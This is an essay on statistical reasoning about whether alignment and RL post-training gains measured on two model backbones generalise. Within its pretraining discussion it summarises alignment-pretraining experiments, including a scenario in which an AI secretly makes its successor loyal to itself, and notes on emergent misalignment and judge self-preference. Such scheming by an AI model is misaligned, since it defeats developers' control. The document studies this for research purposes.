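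Mid-training left Llama's architecture and tokenizer unchanged, so neither can have held it back. Swapping Qwen for Llama could not have shown this. But the experiment doesn't show which part of Qwen's pretraining made the difference for Qwen. Llama received long solutions written by stronger reasoning models, and some of the added problems came from the same sources as the tests. The team also adopted a new prompt for reinforcement learning after long solutions made training unstable. They chose it using a mid-trained Llama, so it may have suited their own models better than Qwen.

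### What happens when the reward is only agreement

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used two OctoThinker models in a wider comparison of 11 checkpoints, six from the Qwen family and five built on Llama. They trained all 11 with a majority-vote reward, as in TTRL. This reward measures only agreement among a model's own answers, so a model can get the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. Accuracy typically rises at first and then collapses as the model's answers become more uniform.

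The most useful comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B and OctoThinker-8B, which is the same Llama model with added mid-training. Llama failed at around step 40, and OctoThinker lasted longer but also collapsed. In the Qwen family, the general Qwen2.5-1.5B reached complete agreement by step 180, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable. Extra math in pretraining therefore helped in both families, but in Llama it only delayed the failure. The team had tuned the method on a Qwen3 model, which may have put the Llama models at a disadvantage.

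He et al. also propose using the timing of collapse to predict which base models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. They define collapse as the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1 percent. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning. The test required no correct answers and used less than a fifth of the tokens that full training runs would have used.

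This could help a team choose a second backbone, but seven models is a small sample. In the quickest version of the test, they collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted more than 100, so a strong correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. It would be more useful to know whether the test can rank models within a group.

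### Pretraining from scratch on known data

Even after mid-training, outsiders don't know most of the data a Llama model was trained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open datasets. They trained nearly all of the models on the same mathematical documents, but varied which sets of solved problems they added and how often they repeated each set.

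TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, in two recognizable formats, while OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in words. The team could therefore tell which dataset an answer resembled. They trained the models with PPO on problems from GSM8K, then tested the larger ones on the harder MATH-500:

| Solved problems in pretraining (1B models) | Before PPO | After PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
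| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | +4.8 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% | +4.0 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | +10.2 |
| TinyGSM and both OpenMathInstruct sets | 33.4% | 43.8% | +10.4 |
| OpenMathInstruct2, MMQA (another set) | 34.6% | 44.4% | +9.8 |

The same reinforcement learning added about 10 points when pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2 and 4 to 5 points when it didn't. The models with OpenMathInstruct2 also closed about three times as much of their headroom. A single pair of gains, such as 10.2 and 4.8, differs by only about one and a half unpaired standard errors, but the three larger gains agree closely, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

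Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gains to pretraining on problems that resemble the test. Both OpenMathInstruct datasets contain such problems, but the paper's figures support this explanation only for OpenMathInstruct2. Adding four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 to TinyGSM raised the starting score but not the gain.

A comparison on the 150-million-parameter models is cleaner because only the number of passes over one dataset changed. The model pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 initially wrote 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in TinyGSM's. Reinforcement learning quickly moved it to the TinyGSM format. With eight passes, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM-style answers were still more accurate, but reinforcement learning moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, which lowered its final score.

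The same algorithm strengthened the better habit in one model and the worse habit in the other. A team that looked only at the formats of the two models' answers before training would have had little warning of this difference.

### One percent of the pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had even tighter control in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, because a program generated every problem their models saw. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations told as a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The same calculation can appear in either setting, so the team could test whether a skill learned in one carries over to the other.

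In one experiment, researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In setting A, the models saw problems with 2 to 20 operations. In setting B, they saw only the simplest problems, which had two operations, and the share of these in the pretraining data varied between models. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half in each setting. An answer counted as correct only if all its steps were right.

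When problems from setting B made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to that setting, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from it. With 1 percent or more, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in setting B, as measured by pass@128. The likely reason is that models with too little exposure almost never produced a correct answer in setting B, so GRPO had almost nothing to reward.

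The 1 percent threshold is specific to this artificial dataset, but the result shows that a small change in pretraining can determine whether a method works at all. A researcher who tested the method only on a model with too little exposure would have concluded that it can't transfer skills between settings.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile the two sides of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning only elicits existing ability. They limited pretraining to problems of 2 to 10 operations and varied the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning problems. On test problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as the elicitation view predicts. On longer test problems, pass@128 improved when the reinforcement-learning problems were slightly beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations. The same method can therefore appear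 to elicit existing ability in one base model and teach new ability in another, depending on what each model's pretraining covered.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Pretraining data can also affect how much an alignment method achieves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse after training on many accounts of AI systems that behave badly. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens across pretraining and mid-training. The first used ordinary web data, and the second used the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third used ordinary data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved badly. The fourth used the same mix, except that the AI systems in its synthetic documents behaved well.

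To measure misalignment, the team wrote 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The team wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios drawn from articles, but held back those drawn from textbooks to see whether the effect would generalize. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

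| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit of good examples extended to the textbook scenarios, but the harm from bad examples did not.

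All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still made the misaligned choice in 34 percent of article scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples. The gap after post-training was 25 points, down from 36 before it.

The gain from post-training also depended on the pretraining. Without a system prompt, the ordinary model's rate fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the filtered model's stayed at 31. The model that had read about badly behaved AI improved most, from 51 to 27 percent, the lowest final rate of the three. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later. Timing seems to matter, since a model that got the bad examples only during mid-training had a rate of 67 percent before post-training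 and still 45 percent afterward.

The exact numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The prompts before and after post-training were not identical, and each kind of data had only one pretraining run. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power seeking in the scenarios. Post-training that targeted those behaviors might have closed more of the gap. The test also measures which of two written options a model picks, which may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

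In a separate comparison, stories about admirable AI characters were much less effective than documents about situations like those in the test. Part of the main result may therefore depend on how closely the documents matched the test scenarios.

The experiment would be easier for other teams to repeat if it required less pretraining. Adding 1 billion tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them from synthetic documents about good behavior, left a rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when such documents were included throughout pretraining. A team could therefore modify several existing base models this way and check whether the benefit appears in each family.

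### Does the effect last through other kinds of training?

Later evidence is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarizes two studies that trained models on synthetic documents before post-training. In one, training on documents about a constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave) improved the model's behavior on new agent tasks, and the benefit could last through reinforcement learning. In the other, the effects of the documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, and the models showed no clear improvement on more realistic tests. This matters because Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning or reasoning training.

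*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a small artificial test of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more widely. The experiment varied the share of bad examples in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, then applied the same alignment training before the narrow bad training. On an easy task, the share had little effect on how far the bad behavior spread, but on a hard one, wide spread seemed to depend on the model having seen the bad behavior in pretraining.

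### How much small models can tell us about large ones

These experiments are more controlled but less realistic. The 100-million-parameter models were trained only on synthetic arithmetic, so they lacked the varied knowledge that a normal model could use in a new setting. The 6.9-billion-parameter models are more realistic, but Tice and colleagues place them close to Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Training each one took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team could not repeat the runs with different seeds.

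*Echo Chamber* shows that the effect of reinforcement learning can depend on model size. With TinyGSM and both OpenMathInstruct sets in pretraining, reinforcement learning moved the 150-million-parameter model to TinyGSM-style code. It moved the 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same data, to solutions in words, although that model had initially written few of these and its code had been more accurate. A result that can change between two models this small may not hold for one hundreds of times larger.

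These experiments are strong evidence that pretraining can change what an alignment method achieves, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current commercial models.

### When only the combination works

It is natural to ask what share of an improvement comes from pretraining and what share from the method. Sometimes the question has no single answer. Suppose a team pretrains two models, one of them with some added worked examples, and tests both before and after reinforcement learning:

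| Pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 |
| With added examples | 10 | 50 |

Neither the added examples nor reinforcement learning adds any points alone, but together they add 40. Reinforcement learning raises the second model's score by 40 points, and after reinforcement learning that model scores 40 points higher than the first, so either the method or the examples could be credited with the whole gain. Both calculations are correct, but adding them together would count the same 40 points twice. Giving each 20 points would be a convention, because the experiment doesn't show how to divide the credit.

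The 18-point lead in the earlier invented example has a milder form of the same problem. Changing the backbone first credits 10 points to the backbone and 8 to the method. Changing the method first credits only 2 points to the method, its gain on backbone B, and 16 to the backbone. The 6-point difference between these splits is the interaction.

If the method and the backbone both change, the share of the improvement credited to the method depends on which change is counted first, unless the interaction between them is zero. The method's gain on a particular backbone is still well defined, and someone deciding whether to use the method on that backbone needs to know only that gain.

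## What agreement between two backbones can establish

Most readers plan to use a backbone on which the method hasn't been tested, so they want to know what gains on, say, a Qwen and a Llama model imply for a third, untested model. Someone who plans to use one of the tested backbones only needs to know the gain on that backbone.

Generalizing from two backbones is a sampling problem, like judging a country's opinion from a poll. The population is every backbone on which someone might use the method, and the sample is the two that the team tested. Test questions and training seeds are samples too, but adding more of them doesn't make up for having only two backbones.

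Suppose the method's true gain varies between backbones with a standard deviation of 3 points. An average over two backbones then has a standard error of 3 ÷ √2, or about 2.1 points, even if the team measures both gains perfectly. If retraining also adds a standard deviation of 2 points to each score, a team that can afford 12 pairs of training runs (one run with each method) does better to spread them out:

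| 12 pairs of runs | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| 2 backbones, 6 seeds each | 2.3 points |
| 6 backbones, 2 seeds each | 1.5 points |
| 12 backbones, 1 seed each | 1.2 points |

These figures leave out tuning and the error from test questions. Tuning is the main reason not to use 12 backbones, since each one needs its own search for good settings.

### An old mistake about nouns and verbs

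In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this same problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and illustrated it with a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman had proposed in 1964. Ball, Chen and Herley retell it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people, and finds that they do better on the nouns. Another experimenter picks different words and finds the opposite. Both differences can be statistically significant. Each is real for the words in that experiment, so it would probably recur with new participants, but neither holds for nouns and verbs in general.

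An experiment that uses a sample of words to draw conclusions about words in general should treat them as a random effect, which *Intuitive Logic Revisited* describes as a factor whose levels researchers consider a sample from a larger population. It is a mistake to treat them as a fixed effect, as if any other words would have given the same result. A paper that tests two backbones and draws a conclusion about language models in general makes the same mistake if its error bars account only for variation between questions.

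Testing more people doesn't make up for testing too few words, and it can make the conclusion look much more reliable than it is. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) simulated brain-imaging experiments in which responses varied moderately between stimuli. The standard analysis made the evidence look about 1.2 times as strong as it was with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and three times as strong with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and two backbones is far more lopsided than that. According to Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the false positive rate can in extreme cases be at least ten times what the researcher intended.

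Language models have the same problem. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in random lists of 20 items. It was right 48.2 percent of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2 percent when it came after. With 500 lists per condition, the usual margin of error is about 4 points, but that accounts only for variation in which lists were sampled.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a more extreme case in a measure of whether a model's internal activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. The measure depends on a pair of example prompts, and Noël tried 36 pairs on four Qwen2.5 models. Larger models tended to score higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15. The standard design with one pair had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, while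 unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541.

Raaijmakers and coworkers replied to Clark that experimenters rarely pick words at random. Experimenters often match the words in each condition carefully, which removes much of the bias. Schuurman (2011) summarizes this reply in a set of seminar slides. Running both methods on the same backbone is also a form of matching. It cancels differences in how good the backbones are to begin with, but not differences in how much each one gains, and whether a method carries over depends on those gains.

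### From one checkpoint to a training procedure

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to pretrained language models. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, an early Google language model, but most relied on a single public checkpoint, so it was unclear whether their conclusions held for the training procedure or only for that checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues therefore pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data.

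Sellam and colleagues used the 25 checkpoints to test a way of reducing gender bias, which continues pretraining on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. For 60 occupations, they measured the correlation between a system's gender associations and US employment statistics. Before the extra training, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the checkpoint, so a team with only one checkpoint could have reported a starting level of bias anywhere in that range. They compared each checkpoint with its own treated version, which amounts to repeating a matched-backbone comparison 25 times, and found that the average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

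They then asked whether pretraining on the swapped text from the start works better than adding it at the end. The average correlation was 0.064 lower, but the strength of the evidence depended on which sources of error they counted:

| Source of error counted | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

To account for variation across both checkpoints and occupations, they repeatedly drew 25 checkpoints and 60 occupations at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. A researcher who considered only the variation across seeds would have reported a clear success.

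All 25 checkpoints have the same architecture and much the same training data, so these results generalize only to other runs of BERT's pretraining. Differences between model families add to this variation. Few researchers could repeat the exercise with current models. Tice and colleagues, for example, had the budget for only one pretraining run per kind of data.

### Two successes out of two

The simplest way to generalize from a sample of backbones is to count successes. If a method helps a share p of all backbones, the chance that it helps every one of n randomly drawn backbones is pⁿ. The 95 percent lower bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

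lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes | Lower bound on the share of backbones the method helps |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% |

Two successes out of two are compatible with a method that fails on more than three-quarters of backbones. Five successes out of five are needed to put the lower bound on the success rate above one half, and 14 out of 14 to put it above 80 percent. If one of five backbones fails, the bound is only 34 percent.

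The 22 percent bound is too high for most papers, because a team usually develops its method on the first backbone and keeps changing it until it works there. Success on that backbone was close to guaranteed, so it is weak evidence about other backbones. If the second backbone is the only real test, the bound is 5 percent. Kang and colleagues developed their training loop on Qwen3-8B and repeated it on two more models, so only those two count as tests.

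These are worst cases, and a reader may have good reasons to expect better. A method with a well-understood mechanism is more credible from the start than one found by trial and error. But that credibility comes from the mechanism, and success on two backbones adds only modestly to it.

### The average gain and the gain on the next backbone

Counting successes ignores the size of the gains. Suppose a method gains 6 points on one backbone and 4 on another. The average is 5, and the two results look reassuringly close. The interval for the average gain over the whole population of backbones is:

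average ± t × (standard deviation of the gains ÷ √n)

For a 95 percent interval, the multiplier t is close to 2 with a large sample of backbones but 12.7 with only two. The two gains here have a standard deviation of 1.4, so their average of 5 has a standard error of 1 and the interval runs from −7.7 to 17.7.

A prediction interval answers a different question, namely what gain to expect on the next backbone. It is wider because the next backbone will differ from the average:

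average ± t × standard deviation of the gains × √(1 + 1/n)

| Gains so far | Interval for the average gain | Prediction interval for the next backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | −7.7 to 17.7 | −17.0 to 27.0 |
| 6, 4, 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0.0 to 10.0 |
| 6, 4, 5, 6, 4 | 3.8 to 6.2 | 2.0 to 8.0 |

Adding a third backbone helps a great deal, mainly because two give the team almost no information about how much gains vary. Two gains that differ by 2 points are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.6 to 45 points. They may be close because the method works about equally well on every backbone, or by luck.

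An interval of −7.7 to 17.7 is implausibly wide to anyone familiar with post-training, because few methods have gains that vary that much. If similar methods had gains with a standard deviation of about 3 points across many backbones, the team could use that figure instead of its own estimate, and the interval would shrink to roughly 0.8 to 9.2. This is reasonable if the team says where the figure came from, because the conclusion would then depend mostly on the other methods.

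### Why random-effects models break down with two groups

The intervals above mix two kinds of variation, because measured gains differ partly through real differences between backbones and partly through measurement error. A random-effects model tries to separate them:

measured gain = average gain + this backbone's deviation + measurement error

The model estimates how much the deviations vary by checking whether the gains differ more than measurement error would explain. One common version is the DerSimonian–Laird method, from medical statistics. For two gains with equal standard errors, it reduces to:

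variance between backbones = (difference between gains)² ÷ 2 − (standard error of one gain)²

With gains of 6 and 4 and a standard error of 2.2 points each, the estimated variance between backbones is 2 − 4.8, which is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the analysis sets it to zero, in effect assuming that the alignment method helps every backbone equally. The interval for the average gain is then 1.9 to 8.1, so the same two gains that were compatible with a loss of 7.7 points now appear to prove that the alignment method works in general. But the analysis is too sensitive to differences of a few points to be much use. With gains of 8 and 2, as in the earlier invented example, the estimated standard deviation between backbones rises from zero to 3.6 points and the interval becomes −0.9 to 10.9.

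Variation between groups can be hard to estimate even when there are more than two. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting knowledge about words when they translate, initially let the effects of its experimental conditions vary by model. The fits were singular, which usually means that the software estimates some variance as zero or can't tell two sources of variation apart. The final analysis lets models differ only in their overall level. Noël estimated the variation between model families using seven models from three families, and that estimate also ended up at its boundary. Adding a fourth family sharply raised one reliability coefficient, but that family's models covered a different range of sizes, so Noël treats the new figure only as a sensitivity check.

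With enough models, letting effects vary across them can reveal differences that an average hides. *DEPART* (2026) compares seven models across 54 languages and examines, among other things, how many tokens each tokenizer uses per word. Tokenizers from different families put different languages at a disadvantage, and a single pooled estimate averages these opposing effects toward zero. Similarly, a method that raises the scores of half of all backbones by 6 points and lowers the rest by 6 has an average gain of zero, even though it changes every backbone's score.

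Readers should also check what the groups in a random-effects model are. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, used the DerSimonian–Laird random-effects method to combine results from three training seeds, all on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model trained with GRPO solved 63.4 percent of problems on the first attempt (interval 59.8 to 66.9), compared with 57.1 percent (53.8 to 60.5) after fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers. These intervals reflect variation across seeds and questions, but not across backbones.

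In the same experiment, GRPO made the small Qwen model's output less varied with all three seeds. But Rath and colleagues note that other researchers found the opposite with GRPO on two larger models that had already been trained on a reasoning model's answers. They suggest that whether GRPO increases or reduces variety depends on model size, starting checkpoint and task difficulty. More seeds on the small Qwen model would have made the result look firmer without showing that it might not hold for other models.

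### How many of the tested backbones improved?

A team may only want to report how many of the backbones it tested really improved, rather than generalize to all backbones. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) studies this question for datasets. Researchers often count the datasets on which their algorithm wins significantly, and this count tends to be too high. If a researcher compares two equally good algorithms on 100 independent datasets at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false win is 99.4 percent.

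Their remedy tests the claim that the method truly wins in at least u of N cases. It puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest and calculates:

p-value for the claim = (N − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value

With two backbones, the p-value for "at least one improved" is twice the smaller of the two backbones' p-values, and the p-value for "both improved" is the larger. In the invented example, the gains of 8 points on A and 2 points on B each had an unpaired standard error of 3.1, which gives one-sided p-values of about 0.005 and 0.26. The team can claim that the method helped at least one backbone (p = 0.01), but not that it helped both (p = 0.26), because a strong result on A can't make up for a weak one on B.

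The correction can make a large difference. Dror and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of two sentiment classifiers across 12 pairs of product categories. One classifier had 10 significant wins before the correction, but the evidence supported claiming only 6 after it.

They also describe a more powerful version for independent results. When they simulated 100 partly correlated datasets with no real differences, that version falsely reported at least one win 23 percent of the time, while the formula above did so less than 5 percent of the time. Teams normally test all their backbones on the same questions, so the results are not independent and the formula above is the safer choice.

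The 22 percent bound concerns backbones that the team did not test, so even overwhelming evidence that both tested backbones improved would not change it.

### Are two backbones really two draws?

Teams don't draw their backbones at random or independently, although all the generalizations so far assume they do. Researchers choose models that are popular, convenient and small enough for their GPUs, and developers train those models on overlapping data. Most pretraining data comes from the same public web, including copies of benchmark questions. Many developers also train on synthetic text, often from the same few stronger models. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned both Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. If a team tests a method on one of each, the backbones come from different families, but a gain on both could still depend on patterns that both learned from R1's answers.

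Statisticians describe this with an effective number of observations. If the gains on any two backbones have a correlation of ρ, then n backbones give as much information about the average gain as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For two backbones, that is 2 ÷ (1 + ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Two backbones are worth | Five backbones are worth | Unlimited backbones are worth |
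|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

If results on similar backbones have a correlation of 0.5, any number of those backbones provides no more evidence than two independent ones. Correlation also lowers the bound on the share of backbones that benefit. When a method succeeds on two out of two backbones, the lower bound is 22 percent if the outcomes are independent and 9 percent if their correlation is 0.5.

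A team can't detect this correlation from its own two gains. Suppose a method adds 5 points to models that saw the benchmark in pretraining and nothing to the rest. Two models that saw it might show gains of 6 and 4. Their shared exposure raises both gains, and a reader who didn't know about it would take the close agreement as a sign that the method's gains carry over to other models.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

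Nobody seems to have measured ρ for the gains from post-training, but there is good evidence that different models' errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
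| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after accounting for other features. More accurate models also agreed more, regardless of developer. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two backbones are independent.

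Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

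In a simplified version of the similarity measure that counts only right and wrong answers, two unrelated models that are each 90 percent accurate would match on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher among the more capable models. If this pattern continues, testing two leading backbones will give less independent evidence than testing two weaker ones.

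Models that make similar mistakes could still respond differently to training, and a misleading question can lead very different models to choose the same wrong option. The figures of 60 and 42 percent are not estimates of ρ. Estimating ρ would require a table of many methods' gains on many backbones, and researchers have published few such tables. The contrast between Qwen and Llama under coin-flip rewards suggests that ρ can be low for some methods, while agreement within the Qwen family suggests that it is often high between close relatives.

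Two backbones can also show similar gains because the same judge scored both. Goel and colleagues had language models mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate. If training makes two backbones write more like the judge, both scores can rise without either model getting better. At least one comparison should therefore use a different judge, or a test that needs none.

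A team that tests several models from each family should treat the family as the unit of analysis. Liu and colleagues tested five backbones, but four were Qwen models, so they had two families. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) grouped their 46 datasets into 16 families because many were related, then checked their results by resampling whole families. Two families would be far too few for that check.

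### Picking two successes from five

The calculations also assume that readers see every backbone the team tried. Suppose a method does nothing, so its measured gain is positive half the time by chance. If the team tests it on five backbones, there are 32 equally likely patterns of success and failure. One has no successes and five have exactly one, so the other 26 have at least two. A team that reports only its successes can therefore show a "replicated" gain 81 percent of the time. With ten backbones, the figure is 99 percent.

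Requiring statistical significance helps a lot but doesn't remove the problem. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false success, two backbones chosen in advance will both succeed by chance 0.25 percent of the time. At least two out of five will succeed 2.3 percent of the time, which is nine times as often.

Selecting the best two of five backbones also inflates the measured gains. If the true gain is zero on all five and each measured gain has a standard error of 3.1 points, the two largest gains will average about 2.6 points.

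This selection can happen without dishonesty. A team may drop a backbone because training was unstable or its scores looked too low to be right. These are often good reasons, but looking for them only after a disappointing result introduces bias. A replication on a second backbone is also easier to get into a paper if it works, so readers see an unrepresentative sample even when each team reports everything it planned to.

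The best protection against selective reporting is to name the backbones before training and report the results for all of them. Retests by other groups also help, since those groups have less reason to hide a failure. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods on ten backbones, and the failures on Llama and OLMo were the most useful results.

### What two agreeing gains rule out

If both gains are well measured, the baseline was a competing method on both backbones, and the team hid nothing, then the gain doesn't depend on a quirk that only one of the backbones has. For example, a method that needed Qwen's habit of writing code would not have worked on a Llama model that never writes code. Ruling out such quirks is valuable because many striking results on Qwen would have failed this test.

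Agreement between two backbones doesn't rule out that the gains depend on a quirk both share. Two models can agree only because they saw the same benchmark in pretraining or learned from the same teacher.

Agreement also does not show which part of a recipe is responsible for the gains. If the method uses new training data and the baseline does not, the data alone could produce the gains on both backbones. Testing more backbones would not resolve this, because each comparison would have the same difference in data.

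Gains on two backbones may have different causes. A method could help one model by teaching it where to put its answer and another by stopping it from repeating itself. Both scores would rise, but a third model with neither problem would gain nothing. Teams can check for this by comparing which questions each model does better on and how its answers changed.

Two backbones with 7 or 8 billion parameters are a sample of models of about that size. A statistical interval computed from them does not cover a model with 400 billion parameters, or one that a developer will train next year with different data. To extrapolate to such models, people need an argument about why the method works, or a trend across several sizes.

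### A second backbone that lacks the suspected cause

A good reply to much of this skepticism is that scientists seldom learn by random sampling. They choose cases where a rival explanation predicts a different result. A second backbone that lacks the suspected cause of the gain can therefore be much more informative than one chosen at random.

Suppose a team believes there is a 50 percent chance that its method works on backbones in general and a 50 percent chance that it works only on backbones that write code when they reason. The team's test detects a gain 90 percent of the time where the method works, and gives a false success 5 percent of the time where it doesn't. Sixty percent of all backbones write code when they reason.

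| Second backbone | Chance that the method is general, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 62% | 19% |
| Known not to write code | 95% | 10% |

Success on the random backbone barely changes the odds between the two explanations, because it was likely under both. Success on the chosen backbone is nearly conclusive, and failure there is also more informative than failure on the random one.

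This requires the team to have a specific suspicion and check that the backbone lacks the suspected cause. Shao and colleagues could check this for code by reading the models' answers before training. Contamination is harder to check because most developers don't publish their data, although OLMo's data is open and can be searched. The team can also remove the cause from the test instead of the model, as Wu and colleagues did with newly generated arithmetic. The best option is to make two versions of a backbone that differ only in the suspected cause, as in the experiments that changed pretraining.

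A backbone chosen because it lacks one suspected cause of the gains tests only that cause. SimPO's early lead over DPO on both Mistral and Llama was good evidence that it wasn't a quirk of either family, but nobody had picked those families because they lacked a suspected cause. Because a chosen backbone isn't a random draw, the 22 percent bound no longer applies. The team learns more about why the method works but less about how often it does. I think that is worthwhile for most methods, since two random draws reveal so little about how often a method works.

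### When the method fails on the second backbone

A failure on the second backbone is more decisive than a success only if the method itself failed, because one real exception disproves the claim that the method works on every backbone. A flat score can have several causes, and most of them are not failures of the method.

Chance may be the most common reason a method appears to work on one backbone and fail on another. Suppose a method truly adds 5 points to both backbones, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 3.1 points. Each gain then has only a 36 percent chance of reaching significance. There is a 13 percent chance that both are significant and a 46 percent chance that exactly one is, so a split result is the most likely outcome even though the method helps both backbones equally.

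The team can learn more from the interval for the gain on B than from whether it includes zero. In the invented example it ran from −4.1 to 8.1 points, so B might have gained as much as A appeared to. An interval from −1 to 1 would instead be evidence that the method does little on B.

Poor tuning is the next possible explanation for a weak result. Ma and Anand's Llama model did much better once they lowered the learning rate from the value that had suited Qwen. A team that kept the old rate would have blamed the method or the model.

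The second backbone may also have no room to improve on the chosen test. In the experiment by Rath and colleagues, the model solved about 97 percent of grade-school problems within 32 attempts after each of the three kinds of training, so even a much better method could have added only about 3 points. A harder test can help, but if the model can't solve any of it, that test may not show a difference either.

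Alternatively, the backbone may lack something the method needs. Rath and colleagues kept only training problems that their Qwen model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, so that GRPO would have something to learn from. Those problems suit that model, but a weaker backbone might solve one only 2 percent of the time. It would then get all eight answers wrong in 85 percent of groups, leaving GRPO little to learn from. This is a limit on the method, but a narrower one than "it doesn't work on Llama". A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand might fix it, as priming did for Llama on the Countdown game.

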